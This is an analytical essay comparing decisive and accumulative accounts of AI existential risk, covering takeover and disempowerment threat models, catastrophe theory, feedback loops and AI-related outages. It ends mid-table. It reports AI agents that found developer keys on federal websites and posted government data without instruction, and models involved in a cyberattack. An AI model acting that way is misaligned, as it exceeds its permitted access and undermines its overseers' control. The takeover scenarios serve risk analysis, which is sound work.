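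A gradual process could end in a collapse, in which the institutions and technology that support civilization stop working, or in a loss of control, in which they may work very well. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines permanent disempowerment as the loss of meaningful influence over civilization's long-term direction, with no realistic way to regain it, and notes that people could be alive and prosperous throughout. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) treats control at the scale of humanity as the capacity to set and reset our collective goals. People could lose that capacity through many local decisions to delegate, most of them sensible.

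| Account | One source or many | Fast or slow | Trigger | Ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligent takeover | One | Fast | None needed | Loss of control or extinction |
| Kasirzadeh's MISTER | Many | Slow, then fast | Cyberattack on power grids | Collapse |
| Vredenburgh's banks, applied to AI | Many | Slow, then fast | A shock that hits shared weaknesses | Usually collapse |
| Bales's polycrisis | Many | Slow at first | Optional | Usually loss of control |
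| Gradual disempowerment | Many | Slow | None | Loss of control, possibly extinction |
| Christiano's measurable goals | Many | Slow | None | Loss of control |
| Christiano's influence-seeking systems | Many | Slow, then fast | War, disaster or cyberattack | Loss of control |

Even if each question has only two answers, there are sixteen possible combinations, and Kasirzadeh's two hypotheses are two of them. For example, another combination is a slow danger with a single source, such as one company gradually gaining a monopoly on advanced AI and then on political power. A danger could also be fast but have many sources, as it would if the automated weapons of several countries escalated a border incident into a nuclear war within an hour. Kasirzadeh writes at the end of the paper that there may be other pathways besides the two.

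The answers matter because they suggest different defences. A ban on training the most powerful systems might stop a danger from a single source, but it would do little about thousands of weaker systems already in use. Food stocks and spare transformers would help after a collapse, but they would not help people who had enough to eat and no influence.

### Does the trigger make the ending decisive?

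Any catastrophe with a trigger has a last moment at which people could still have avoided it. Ord calls any true existential catastrophe the decisive moment of human history, and by that definition the blackout in MISTER is as decisive as a robot uprising. One might conclude that the accumulative hypothesis is just the decisive one with a longer account of the events leading up to the catastrophe.

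However, if a takeover by a vastly superior system would succeed even against a healthy society, earlier erosion is irrelevant, whereas MISTER depends on it. Suppose a healthy society can survive any shock below 100, and years of AI harm reduce that figure to 60. The erosion then changes the outcome only for shocks between 60 and 100. With or without it, society would survive a shock of 40 but not one of 150.

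But AI may change both numbers. For example, it might lower the survivable shock from 100 to 60 and raise the largest likely shock from 50 to 80. Neither change would be fatal by itself, because a healthy society could survive a shock of 80 and a weakened one could survive a shock of 50, but a weakened society could not survive a shock of 80. Removing either cause would have prevented the catastrophe, so it would be pointless to ask whether it was decisive or accumulative. MISTER is probably such a case, because the attacks on the grid get stronger while society gets weaker.

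Gradual disempowerment has no trigger, so there might be no date that a historian could identify as the moment humanity lost control, even if there was a point of no return. This makes it a better example of a catastrophe without a decisive event than the scenario Kasirzadeh wrote to illustrate one.

### Does erosion just make a takeover easier?

Bales's takeover pathway poses a more serious challenge to the distinction. Sceptics often doubt that an AI system would be capable enough to overpower humanity, or would want power enough to risk trying. Bales accepts that these doubts have some force today, but thinks they would have less after a polycrisis. By then, companies and governments might have given AI systems most of the power they would need to take over. A distracted and divided public would be less likely to notice an attempt or agree on how to stop it. A less capable system could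 then succeed, and because an attempt would be less risky, a system with a weaker desire for power might make one.

Bales also cites a suggestion that the Spanish conquered parts of South America more easily than North America because power in South America was concentrated, so one strike could capture most of it. By the same reasoning, a world run from a few data centres might be easier to seize than one with many independent governments. The parallel is suggestive at most, since disease, geography and local politics also differed.

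This argument still assumes that AI seeks power, so it is not a separate reason to expect a takeover, as Bales acknowledges. A series of AI disasters might also have the opposite effect and make people far more careful about giving power to machines. Bales doubts that this caution would outweigh the damage to society's ability to act, but offers no evidence. Which effect is larger probably depends on whether the disasters come early enough to influence the rules.

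If the argument is right, some catastrophes belong to both hypotheses, and adding the two probabilities would count them twice. Suppose a takeover has a 10 percent chance, a catastrophe that needs years of erosion has a 5 percent chance, and 3 percentage points of each are takeovers that succeed only because of the erosion. The total is then 12 percent, not 15. Reducing the erosion could remove up to 5 points of risk, 3 of them from takeovers. People who care only about superintelligence would therefore have some reason to support work on disinformation and infrastructure, though they might still find it a less efficient use of money than work on the AI systems themselves.

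A slow route to catastrophe also needs decades in which no faster one happens. If a superintelligent system took over in 2032, an erosion that would have become fatal in 2060 would never get that far. METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before is therefore some reason to doubt that MISTER has time to unfold. It is weaker evidence against gradual disempowerment, because better AI would also replace people sooner.

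The hypotheses exclude each other only if each claims to describe all AI existential risk. Kasirzadeh's formal definitions can be read that way, but Kasirzadeh also writes that AI risks do not "exclusively" take the decisive form, which leaves room for both. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* similarly calls harmful events and harmful trends "not mutually exclusive categories", because accumulated effects may contribute to a later catastrophe. The useful disagreement is about how much of the risk takes each form.

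### Observations that would separate the accounts

MISTER and gradual disempowerment differ most clearly in what happens to states and infrastructure. In MISTER, markets, power grids and governments become less reliable, whereas in gradual disempowerment, crime might fall and public services improve while voters lose influence. If countries that relied heavily on AI recovered from blackouts and market crashes more slowly over the next twenty years, that would favour MISTER. If they recovered faster but their governments paid less attention to citizens, that would favour gradual disempowerment. Bales's model could fit either trend, so it would need to specify which states weaken, and when, before this evidence could count for or against it.

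Kulveit and colleagues propose several measures of human influence, including AI's share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes, and how much money AI systems spend without supervision. They also suggest using the complexity of legislation to indicate how well people can understand their laws. That seems a poor measure, because laws can grow complicated for reasons unrelated to AI. Labour's share of GDP is more promising because it has been stable for so long. A fall from 60 percent to 40 would be strong evidence that the economy depended less on people, but it would not show that governments had stopped serving them. To test that, researchers would have to compare states that came to rely on AI revenue with states that still depended on taxing wages.

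Opposition is also observable. Jedlička expects AI to provoke movements and counter-movements that could slow, reverse or redirect its adoption, and thinks that the expectation of very advanced AI alone might cause a sudden social break before the technology arrives. The Luddites, who fought textile machinery in England, failed, and Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne know of no good example of labour unrest leading to a permanent ban on automation in a whole field. However, they think worries about automation led to the New Jersey law that still forbids drivers to pump their own petrol. They also say that unrest in one country does little to change policy in another. Lasting limits on automation in several major economies would therefore be strong evidence against gradual disempowerment, but a limit in only one would be weak evidence.

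The decisive view would gain support if one developer's lead over its rivals kept growing, or if researchers repeatedly caught advanced models concealing goals of their own. If the leading developers stayed within a few months of one another for many years, a takeover by a single system would look less likely. A lasting plateau in AI's abilities would be even stronger evidence against such a takeover. MISTER would remain plausible after such a plateau, but gradual disempowerment would remain plausible only if AI could already replace most workers.

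In all of these comparisons, cause and effect are hard to separate. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* gives the example of someone who becomes isolated while using an AI assistant. The assistant might have caused the isolation, or the person might have turned to it because they were already lonely. Similarly, a country with failing institutions might adopt AI to replace them. Researchers would have to measure resilience before and after adoption, preferably in countries that adopted AI at different times for reasons unrelated to their resilience.

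A huge cyberattack carried out with AI would do little to show which account is right, because it could be the first move of a takeover, another shock to a weakening society, or a crime that people recover from within a month. It would show that shocks were getting larger. To learn whether society was also getting weaker, researchers would have to compare the recovery with recoveries from earlier shocks of similar size.

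## The case that the systems language is only metaphor

Terms such as "threshold" and "cascade" can make a story about the future sound like a scientific result. A sceptic might accept that AI does many kinds of harm, and that these harms interact, but object that this vocabulary adds nothing. "Society crosses a threshold and collapses" may mean only that things get worse and then much worse. The sceptic can also point to a precedent from the 1970s, when a mathematical theory of sudden change spread into psychology, economics and politics, and critics soon badly damaged the reputation of its social applications.

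### Catastrophe theory and the prison riots

René Thom's catastrophe theory concerns systems that settle where a quantity called a potential is lowest, as a ball settles at the bottom of a valley. Slow changes in outside conditions reshape the valleys, and if the ball's valley disappears, the ball suddenly rolls into another. Thom showed that if no more than four conditions are changing, such jumps come in only seven basic types. *Zeeman's Catastrophe Machine* sets out the strict conditions on this result. The system must settle so fast that the time it takes doesn't matter, and the seven types describe only the general shape of what happens near a jump, not its size or position.

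The mathematician Christopher Zeeman, who gave the theory its name, thought its most important uses might be in biology and the social sciences. The main example in Zeeman's *Scientific American* article *Catastrophe Theory* (1976) is a dog that is both angry and frightened. Such a dog will probably attack or flee, and is least likely to stay neutral. Zeeman drew its behaviour as a surface above a plane with one axis for rage and one for fear. Where both are high, the surface folds over itself, which gives two likely behaviours with an unlikely one between them. An attacking dog that becomes steadily more afraid keeps attacking until it reaches the edge of the fold, then suddenly runs away. Mathematicians call this pattern a cusp. Zeeman found the same pattern in human quarrels, and advised people to state their case and leave if an argument was likely to cause both anger and fear.

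Zeeman and several colleagues applied the cusp to prison riots in *A model for prison disturbances* (1975), and a short conference paper, *Prison disturbances*, followed in 1976. They used records from Gartree, an English prison that had a series of disturbances in 1972. In their model, the amount of disorder depends on tension and alienation, which they estimated from figures the prison already kept, such as how many prisoners reported sick (for tension) and how many were in segregation (for alienation).

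In the standard equation for a cusp, the steady levels of disorder x satisfy

x³ − sx = t

Here t is tension, s is alienation, and all three scales are zero at the tip of the cusp. If s is zero or less, disorder rises smoothly with tension. If s is 3, a quiet prison stays fairly quiet until tension passes 2, and then disorder jumps from −1 to 2. Order does not return until tension falls below −2. The model could explain why the same tension might cause a riot in one prison and only complaints in another, and why concessions that would have prevented a riot might not end it.

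In 1977 the mathematicians Raphael Zahler and Hector Sussmann attacked this kind of work in *Nature*, and an article in *Science* compared the theory to the emperor with no clothes. One complaint was that the models relied on quantities nobody could properly measure. For example, a prisoner might report sick because he is tense, has flu or wants a day off. Another was that researchers fitted the curves after the fact. Thom's theorem doesn't specify where the cusp should go on a plot of tension against alienation, so a researcher can choose where its tip sits, which way it points and how wide it opens. Those choices amount to four adjustable numbers, so some cusp is likely to fit one year of records from one prison.

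Sussmann and Zahler (1978), in *A critique of applied catastrophe theory in the behavioral sciences*, made a more basic objection, which they tested on Isnard and Zeeman's model of war. They argued that the catastrophes in such models are only restatements of the fact that behaviour is discontinuous. Zeeman's account of the dog supports them, because he deduced the folded surface from the observation that an angry, frightened dog does one of two things, so the model cannot explain that observation.

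The objection is too strong for some of Zeeman's other examples, such as his model of fish that guard a nest on a coral reef. The cusp implies that a fish chasing an intruder will go further from its nest than the distance at which a fleeing fish would turn to fight. This does not follow from the fact that fish sometimes fight and sometimes flee, and measuring the two distances could show it to be false.

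In *The Rise and Fall of Catastrophe Theory Applications in Economics*, the economist Rosser (2003) admitted that the theory had been hyped and sometimes misused, but argued that the reaction against it had gone too far. By then, leading economics journals had hardly mentioned the theory for a decade. Mathematicians had never been as enthusiastic, so they had less reason to turn against it. Some researchers kept using the theory without naming it. Rosser's example is a 2003 paper by Wagener on shallow lakes, which involves a fold, one of Thom's seven catastrophes.

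The lake model lasted because researchers can measure phosphorus and study separately how sediment releases it. The model of a toy Zeeman invented lasted for the same reason. The toy is a cardboard disk held by two rubber bands, and it flips suddenly when someone moves the end of one band. The potential is the energy in the stretched bands, so anyone who knows how they stretch can predict where the disk will flip, but no one had comparable knowledge of what kept a prison calm.

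Nobody knows what the potential would be for a civilization, or whether there is one. Kasirzadeh's scenario of collapse, MISTER, is also less specific than the prison model, which had one outcome, two causes, a figure for each and an equation for the threshold. That was not enough to explain a riot, so a list of five broad social problems with no equation is very unlikely to explain the end of civilization.

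### What people mean by a tipping point

Börner and Dijkstra warn that research on tipping points could end up like catastrophe theory. Some scientists use "tipping point" for an exact mathematical event, and others use it loosely for any large, rapid change. Formal definitions also differ. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, defines it as a critical threshold beyond which a system reorganizes, "often abruptly and/or irreversibly", so a change that was neither abrupt nor irreversible could meet the definition.

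| Definition | Reinforcing feedback | Threshold | Lasting change |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC | Not mentioned | Required | Optional |
| Abrams and colleagues | Required | Required | Required, and usually hard to reverse |
| Börner and Dijkstra | Required | Not required | Required, but may be reversible |

In the lake with b = 0.7, a small rise in inflow causes a large but reversible rise in pollution. Abrams and colleagues would not count this as tipping, because there is no threshold. Börner and Dijkstra might, if the lake stayed polluted for long enough. So if a writer says only that AI might push society past a "tipping point", readers cannot tell whether the writer expects permanent ruin or a decade of harm followed by recovery.

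Kasirzadeh uses "tipping point" in two ways. In her account of systems analysis, it is a critical threshold at which a small disturbance can rapidly change the whole system. In MISTER, it is the cyberattack itself, which is a large shock and not a threshold.

Abrams and colleagues blame some of the confusion on differences between fields. Climate scientists have concentrated on thresholds and persistence, ecologists on feedback and alternative stable states, and social scientists on how behaviour spreads through networks. Social scientists have studied thresholds and persistence less systematically, partly because people, unlike lakes, notice what is happening and change their behaviour.

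Börner and Dijkstra try to save the term by defining tipping in a way that researchers can test. They assume that a system normally responds in proportion to the pressure on it, and look for a period in which the response departs from that pattern, a reinforcing loop that explains the departure, and a new pattern that lasts at least as long as the transition did. Suppose trust in institutions falls by two points for each unit of disinformation. If disinformation doubles, a doubled fall in trust fits the proportional pattern, but a fall ten times as large may be a sign of tipping if trust then stays low.

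This shows that the language can have a definite meaning outside mathematics, but the test works best on events that have already happened. If a collapse took twenty years, researchers would need at least twenty more to confirm that it was a tipping event. Anyone trying to prevent the collapse would need evidence about the loop and its strength beforehand.

### A review of 81 papers

In *AI going rogue?*, a review of the assumptions behind papers on AI existential risk, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) examined whether the peer-reviewed literature uses such terms carefully. On 27 September 2024 they searched two large databases of academic journals, Scopus and Web of Science, and found 233 entries. They removed 45 duplicates, chose 110 papers from the abstracts of the other 188, and dropped 29 of those after closer reading. At least two of the three reviewers read each of the remaining 81.

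They found many bold claims with little support, including "speculative calculations of catastrophic tipping points". But the calculations they describe are mostly estimates of when human-level AI will arrive and how likely it is to cause a catastrophe. One paper put the chance of such AI arriving within the next few years at 5 percent, and another argued that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100. None of these forecasts gives the value of a control parameter at which a stable state disappears. The review therefore uses "tipping point" about as loosely as the writers Börner and Dijkstra criticize.

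Its results are also weak evidence about the accumulative hypothesis in particular. The search took place six months before *Philosophical Studies* published Kasirzadeh's paper, and its terms included "rogue AI" and "uncontrollable AI", which skew the results towards stories about a takeover. Bareis and colleagues call the calculations "very widespread" without counting them. They also acknowledge that their databases miss part of the field, and much of the argument about AI risk has appeared in books, blogs and preprints.

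Bareis and colleagues found that almost none of the papers discussed the chips, money, institutions or politics on which AI depends. Kasirzadeh and *Gradual Disempowerment* are less open to this criticism, since markets and governments are their main subject. Bareis and colleagues also argue that numbers make speculation seem precise and make the people speculating look like experts. That warning applies to anyone who tries to repair the systems language by adding figures. If a modeller made up a threshold for social distrust, the claim would look more scientific but be no better supported, which was much of the problem with the prison model.

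### Jedlička's critique

In the August 2026 paper, Jedlička objects that Kasirzadeh and *Gradual Disempowerment* treat technology as the force that drives history and the public as "relatively static onlookers". Jedlička says that in their scenarios feedback is "exclusively" reinforcing, nobody organizes effective opposition, and AI spreads in much the same way everywhere.

Jedlička thinks the scenarios also ignore how people interpret what is happening to them. A sound bank can fail if its customers believe it is about to fail and withdraw their money. Similarly, people's response to AI depends on what they believe it will do. Workers who lose their jobs for some other reason may still blame AI and organize against it, while people whose income depends on AI companies may organize to defend them. Jedlička imagines these groups becoming hostile blocs of "AI-loyalists" and "anti-AI radicals".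 The outcome could differ between countries. The European Union may absorb job losses better because of its social protections, and China's government can control deployment more tightly than the United States does.

The word "exclusively" is too strong. Kasirzadeh assumes that society has some capacity for self-correction, which diminishes as harms accumulate, and she allows for local recoveries. *Gradual Disempowerment* discusses balancing forces at length, including strikes, boycotts, protest and revolution. It also describes cultural "antibodies", the resistance societies develop after experience with things like spam and online propaganda. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI would weaken each of these forces. For instance, they say that a strike is useless if the employer can replace the strikers, and that new forms of manipulation could arrive faster than people learn to resist them.

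The charge that there is no conflict is also inaccurate as stated. MISTER has protests, riots and wars, and companies in it successfully resist the taxes that a basic income would need. But the conflict in it doesn't help. Citizens who resist surveillance get more of it, and no strike, election or lawsuit changes how anyone uses AI. AI also doesn't spread uniformly in MISTER, where the world splits into a US-led bloc and a China-centred bloc with separate technology and finance. *Gradual Disempowerment* does expect a global outcome, but it gives a reason, which is that states that keep relying on people will fall behind states that don't. Jedlička would need to show that a country could limit AI without losing too much wealth or military power, and current differences in regulation don't show that.

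Once corrected, the first charge is still serious, because mentioning self-correction is different from modelling it. Suppose each unit of distrust leads to 1.2 further units. After ten rounds, one initial unit has grown to about 6.2. Now suppose that courts, journalists and voters remove 0.3 of those 1.2 units in each round, leaving 0.9. The initial unit then shrinks to about 0.35 after ten rounds. A fairly weak balancing loop is enough to turn a runaway process into one that fades, so we cannot tell which will happen from a scenario that gives no size for either loop.

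Jedlička's alternative has the same weakness. Jedlička proposes a "social singularity", the point at which responses to the expected arrival of very advanced AI become powerful enough to redirect its development. "Singularity" is also a term from mathematics, but Jedlička gives no measure of how powerful a response must be and no way to tell when the point is near. Jedlička admits that the paper gives no procedure for building scenarios from its mechanisms, and that events could unfold as the gradual accounts describe for a long time before unrest interrupted them.

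Adding conflict also might not make a catastrophe less likely. Organized opposition might slow AI down, but it might instead provoke a crackdown or a civil war, and a war could be the trigger that the MISTER scenario requires. Jedlička's argument is good evidence against a smooth, unopposed slide into catastrophe, but much weaker evidence that society would be safe.

### The reply that good theories start as sketches

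Defenders can answer that theories of this kind usually begin without numbers. Abrams and colleagues write that Henri Poincaré worked out the mathematics of such sudden changes in the late nineteenth century, and that ecologists applied the idea of multiple stable states to nature only in the 1970s. The lake equation dates from 1999. Demanding measured thresholds at the start might have ended a productive line of research. Kasirzadeh's paper is less than three years old, and some of the modelling it calls for has begun, including a fold model by Perrier.

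The comparison is partly fair, but catastrophe theory's social models were also sketches, and most of them produced nothing useful. We remember the sketches that worked, so vague beginnings look more promising than they are.

Ecologists and climate scientists also had observed sudden changes that they needed to explain. Lakes had turned green and stayed green. Ice and sediment records showed abrupt past shifts in climate, which led researchers to ask whether parts of the climate system, such as the Atlantic Ocean's circulation, could settle into more than one state. But there is no record of a civilization collapsing because of AI. Researchers can study financial crises, blackouts and the fall of earlier societies, but each resembles only part of the process that Kasirzadeh describes.

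A second reply is that a threat model need not be a forecast. Bales's comparison with NASA supports this reply, but only up to a point. An engineer who thinks of a way a valve might stick can justify a cheap test without estimating how likely that is. But if the remedy is a second engine, and the spacecraft can carry either that or a heavier heat shield, the engineer needs at least a rough idea of which failure is more likely.

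The same applies to AI. MISTER is a good enough reason to check whether hospitals could work through a long blackout if their AI systems also failed, since the check is cheap and useful in many other emergencies. It also justifies paying someone to model two or three interacting harms, and it can help regulators choose what to monitor. But it cannot show when they should intervene, or that this work should come before other work. As Bareis and colleagues point out, attention given to one future cannot go to another or to a present problem.

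## Whether the feedback loops are specified and real

Kasirzadeh tells the MISTER story, the imagined collapse of 2040, mostly as a series of worsening conditions. The table breaks the story into separate causes and effects, which makes it easier to check. A plus sign means that more of the cause leads to more of the effect, and a minus sign means it leads to less. Kasirzadeh supplies most of the directions but hardly any measures, so the third column lists things researchers could count.

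| Link | Sign | Possible measure | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake videos and propaganda → trust | − | Trust among people who have and haven't seen them | Mixed results in short experiments |
| Trust → belief in propaganda | − | Belief in one false story at different levels of trust | Plausible, but cause and effect are hard to separate |
| Protest → surveillance | + | Police purchases of facial recognition after protests | Found in China |
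| Surveillance → protest | + | Protests after those purchases | The opposite sign in China |
| Surveillance → self-censorship | + | Views of sensitive web pages after news of spying | Found on Wikipedia |
| Automation → unemployment | + | Jobs lost and not replaced | MISTER's 40 percent is an assumption |
| Automated trading → market instability | + | Size and speed of price falls | Found in a crash that lasted minutes |
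| AI-found flaws → hurried patches | + | Days from discovery to installation | Reported in 2026 |
| Hurried patches → outages | + | Share of patches that cause a failure | A few cases, no rate |
| Blackouts → riots | + | Arrests during past blackouts | Varies greatly between blackouts |
| Distrust → time to recover | + | Repair times after similar blackouts | Asserted |

Each row is a single link, and a feedback loop needs a chain of links that leads back to its start. Propaganda and distrust could form a loop, and so could protest and surveillance. But the final collapse mostly runs one way, from blackout to market crash to riots to war. Such a chain can do enormous damage, but it doesn't sustain itself, unlike the phosphorus recycling that keeps a lake green.

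### Automated trading

On 6 May 2010, US share indices were already down by more than 4 percent when they fell another 5 to 6 percent within minutes, then recovered almost as quickly. In a joint report that September, the two US market regulators traced this "flash crash" to a fund company that wanted to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 index, worth about $4.1 billion. The company used a program set to target 9 percent of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price.

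High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and passed them back and forth. In one stretch of 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. This raised the trading volume, so the fund's program sold faster. The loop would speed up the selling by itself if each contract the program sold led to the trading of more than about ten others, because the program's 9 percent share of the new volume would then be larger than the original sale.

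The fall stopped after the futures exchange's software paused trading for five seconds. Buyers returned, and by 3 p.m., less than half an hour after the program started, most shares were back near their earlier prices. The Dow Jones index, which had been down almost 1,000 points, closed 3.2 percent lower. Exchanges cancelled thousands of trades made at absurd prices, and regulators soon required automatic pauses in the trading of individual shares.

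Researchers still dispute the cause of the 2010 flash crash. Andrei Kirilenko and colleagues (2017) found that high-frequency traders did not change how they traded as prices fell, which suggests that they made the crash worse but did not start it. A British trader later pleaded guilty to market manipulation that included placing fake orders that day. On any of these accounts, programs reacted to one another faster than people could step in.

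The programs of 2010 followed fixed rules, and AI traders that learn might behave differently. In simulations by Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji, trading programs learned, without communicating, to avoid competing with one another, which made the market less liquid and its prices less informative. The International Monetary Fund reported in 2024 that AI-driven exchange-traded funds replaced their holdings about once a month, while other actively managed equity funds took more than a year. Low liquidity and rapid trading could make a crash worse, but neither finding shows that AI traders have caused one.

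The flash crash supports MISTER by showing that a reinforcing loop among machines can move an entire market. It also counts against MISTER, because a pause in trading, a very simple balancing mechanism, can stop such a loop, at least when the companies behind the shares are still sound. A pause would help much less if a blackout had closed the companies.

### Disinformation and trust

Experiments show that AI can change people's beliefs. Josh Goldstein and colleagues (2024) had Americans read either real propaganda articles or versions written by GPT-3, an early language model. About 24 percent of people who read no article agreed with the propaganda's claims, compared with 47 percent of those who read the originals and 44 percent of those who read the AI versions. The AI versions were nearly as persuasive as the originals and much cheaper to produce.

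Later models can also argue with individual voters. In an experiment before the 2024 US election, Hause Lin and colleagues found that talking to a chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale. That is several times the usual effect of a political advertisement. However, the participants had agreed to a conversation, and many people would ignore the chatbot outside an experiment.

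These studies measured belief in particular claims or support for a candidate, whereas MISTER depends on a general loss of trust. Cristian Vaccari and Andrew Chadwick (2020) came closer to measuring that. They showed about 2,000 people in Britain versions of a fake video of Barack Obama. The deceptive versions were more likely to leave viewers uncertain than to mislead them, and viewers who were uncertain tended to have less trust in news on social media. Vaccari and Chadwick measured trust just after the video, so the study cannot show whether the effect lasted or spread to courts and governments.

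Some results are reassuring. Soubhik Barari, Christopher Lucas and Kevin Munger found that fake videos convinced nearly half of a US sample that an invented political scandal had happened, but text and audio versions of the story worked just as well. Realistic video may therefore add less to older forms of deception than MISTER assumes. AI can also correct false beliefs. Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand (2024) had about 2,200 people talk with GPT-4 about a conspiracy theory they believed. Their belief fell by about 20 percent on average, and the drop was still there two months later.

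Researchers would need to measure both halves of the loop in the same population to find its strength. Suppose an extra hour of disinformation a week lowers trust by 0.2 points, and each lost point leads people to watch another half hour a week. The gain is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, so the loop increases the original harm by only about 11 percent. If each lost point led to six more hours, the gain would be 1.2, and distrust would keep growing until something else stopped it. The experiments give a rough estimate, under special conditions, of how much disinformation lowers trust, but they don't measure how much lost trust increases viewing.

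### Surveillance and resistance

Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao and colleagues (2023) studied both links in Kasirzadeh's cycle of surveillance and protest. After local unrest in China, governments bought more facial-recognition technology, as Kasirzadeh would expect. But the purchases reduced unrest. One link is positive and the other is negative, so the loop between protest and surveillance is balancing, at least in that setting.

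If protest also restrains a government, surveillance that reduces protest removes that restraint and makes more surveillance possible, which is a reinforcing loop. But this loop would lead towards a stable dictatorship rather than the riots and disorder of MISTER.

Surveillance can also silence people who would never have protested. Jonathon Penney (2016) found that views of Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects fell after Edward Snowden revealed mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency (NSA) in June 2013. Kasirzadeh cites a 2024 study by Daragh Murray and colleagues as showing that self-censorship correlates directly with AI surveillance. That is too strong, because the study relied on interviews in Uganda and Zimbabwe. Interviews can show that people censor themselves and why, but they can't measure how much self-censorship rises as surveillance increases.

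Democracies can push back against surveillance. San Francisco banned its police from using facial recognition in 2019. Kasirzadeh's examples of surveillance in democracies include Poland, where the government used Pegasus spyware against its critics. But voters replaced that government in 2023, and parliament opened an inquiry into the spyware in January 2024. The election shows that the cycle can break, but it is weak evidence that surveillance provokes its own correction, because many other issues also affected the result.

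### Software flaws and outages

A run of outages in November 2026 offers a more recent test of the links between AI and failing infrastructure. Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, reported for the Associated Press on what had failed and why:

| Date | What failed | Reported cause | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 November | Microsoft 365, including email | A hidden defect in a network fix that Microsoft began installing in the summer | Time unclear |
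| 13 November | The Federal Aviation Administration's network | A malfunction | Flights resumed after more than four hours, with further delays and cancellations |
| 16 November | Payments at JPMorgan Chase | A software bug affecting internal hardware | Resolved |
| 17 November | Apple Music, the App Store and AppleCare | An internal update | Disruption was temporary |
| 17 November | An NSA network for classified information | Patching, according to the director of national intelligence | Time unclear |

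The nationwide halt to flights was the longest in 25 years. United Airlines and the hotel company Marriott also had failures that week. The government and the companies said they had no evidence that the outages were linked or that a cyberattack caused them, and Microsoft said AI did not cause its outage. Several failures in one week can look like a cascade even if each has its own cause.

AI does seem to have contributed indirectly to at least one of these outages. In October, AI helped find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language used by many websites, and organizations hurried to install the fixes. Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, said that this patching caused some systems to "not come back up" and that this happened at the NSA. The agency described the work as scheduled routine maintenance. Both descriptions could be true, but only Clayton's connects the outage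 to AI.

Hurried updates caused outages before AI was finding many flaws. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, nearly all of which were running again within a week. To show that AI has made such failures more common, researchers would need to know how many patches organizations install and how often one goes wrong. Suppose a company installs 500 patches a year and one in 1,000 causes a serious outage, an average of one outage every two years. If AI doubles the number of patches and haste doubles the failure rate, the company has two outages a year. This fourfold increase requires no feedback, because the chain of causes runs only one way.

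Attackers could turn the chain into a loop. Grantham-Philips and colleagues describe a Google report on criminals who use AI to work backwards from a security patch to the flaw it fixes. Each published patch then gives attackers a way into every computer without it. Organizations have to patch faster, with less testing, and may need more patches to repair the faulty ones. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, said that AI is better at exploiting bugs than at fixing them, which would favour the attackers. But every working patch also removes a flaw, so a balancing loop also operates.

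Mathis (2026), in *Are AI-driven outages the new normal?*, reported that the outages also set off panic buying. This is a small real example of failures in one part of society changing behaviour in another, as the accumulative hypothesis requires. However, flights, bank payments and Apple's services returned within hours or days, and there was no general collapse. This is consistent with a highly resilient society, but a week of brief outages cannot show how much resilience would remain in a blackout across three continents.

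### How people are pushing back

Testing MISTER fairly means looking as hard for balancing feedback as for reinforcing feedback, and public opinion is one place to start. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a survey of 2,140 US adults, conducted from 24 to 28 September 2026, in which 64 percent thought AI was developing too fast and 8 percent too slowly. Among Democrats, 76 percent said "too fast", as did 54 percent of Republicans. The margin of error was 2.9 points, so there is little doubt about the overall majority.

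Public opinion slows AI only if it changes what governments or companies do, and that link looks weak so far. In the same survey, 39 percent trusted neither party to do a good job on AI, so unhappy voters have no obvious way to use their vote. President Trump rejected the idea of "putting on brakes" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*), although he had just agreed with China's president to share information on AI dangers.

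The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, responded more directly. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had been involved in a cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face. *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (Walker, 2026) reported that by 30 September the FTC was investigating both companies over safety. Two weeks later, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reported that the agency had issued subpoenas. Three months from disclosure to subpoena is quick for a regulator, but a subpoena only collects information. Any restriction on the companies would come later, if at all.

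The companies themselves acted fastest. In late September OpenAI revealed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites over the summer. In one case they found developer keys for Department of Education data, and in another they took public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere without being told to. Hours later the company announced that it had paused training of its latest models, its second halt in three months. It said it would resume only when it was confident it had added enough safeguards.

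That is real balancing feedback, because worrying behaviour led to less training, but its effect is small. Suppose OpenAI's research had doubled in speed, as METR estimated for Anthropic, and all progress stopped for two weeks in every three months. Its average speed would still be about 1.7 times the old one. Some research surely continues during a training pause, so the pauses would slow progress even less than this.

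Anthropic also slowed down, though it said no incident had prompted the decision. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve its alignment and protect it from theft. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to improve later ones. In September, Amodei (2026) had cited the recent speed of AI progress as a reason to slow down in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, so the delay is partly a reaction to that speed.

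### How much time the responses buy

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, put the six-week delay into its model of AI progress. Lifland's *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) reports a median result in which dangerous capabilities arrive only 2 to 3 days later, about 5 to 7 percent of the nominal delay, because research on other improvements continues in the meantime. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect.

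A waiting period does better because it applies to every new model. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same model to estimate the effect on superintelligence (ASI):

| Measure | Full automation of AI research | Automation of nearly all office work | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
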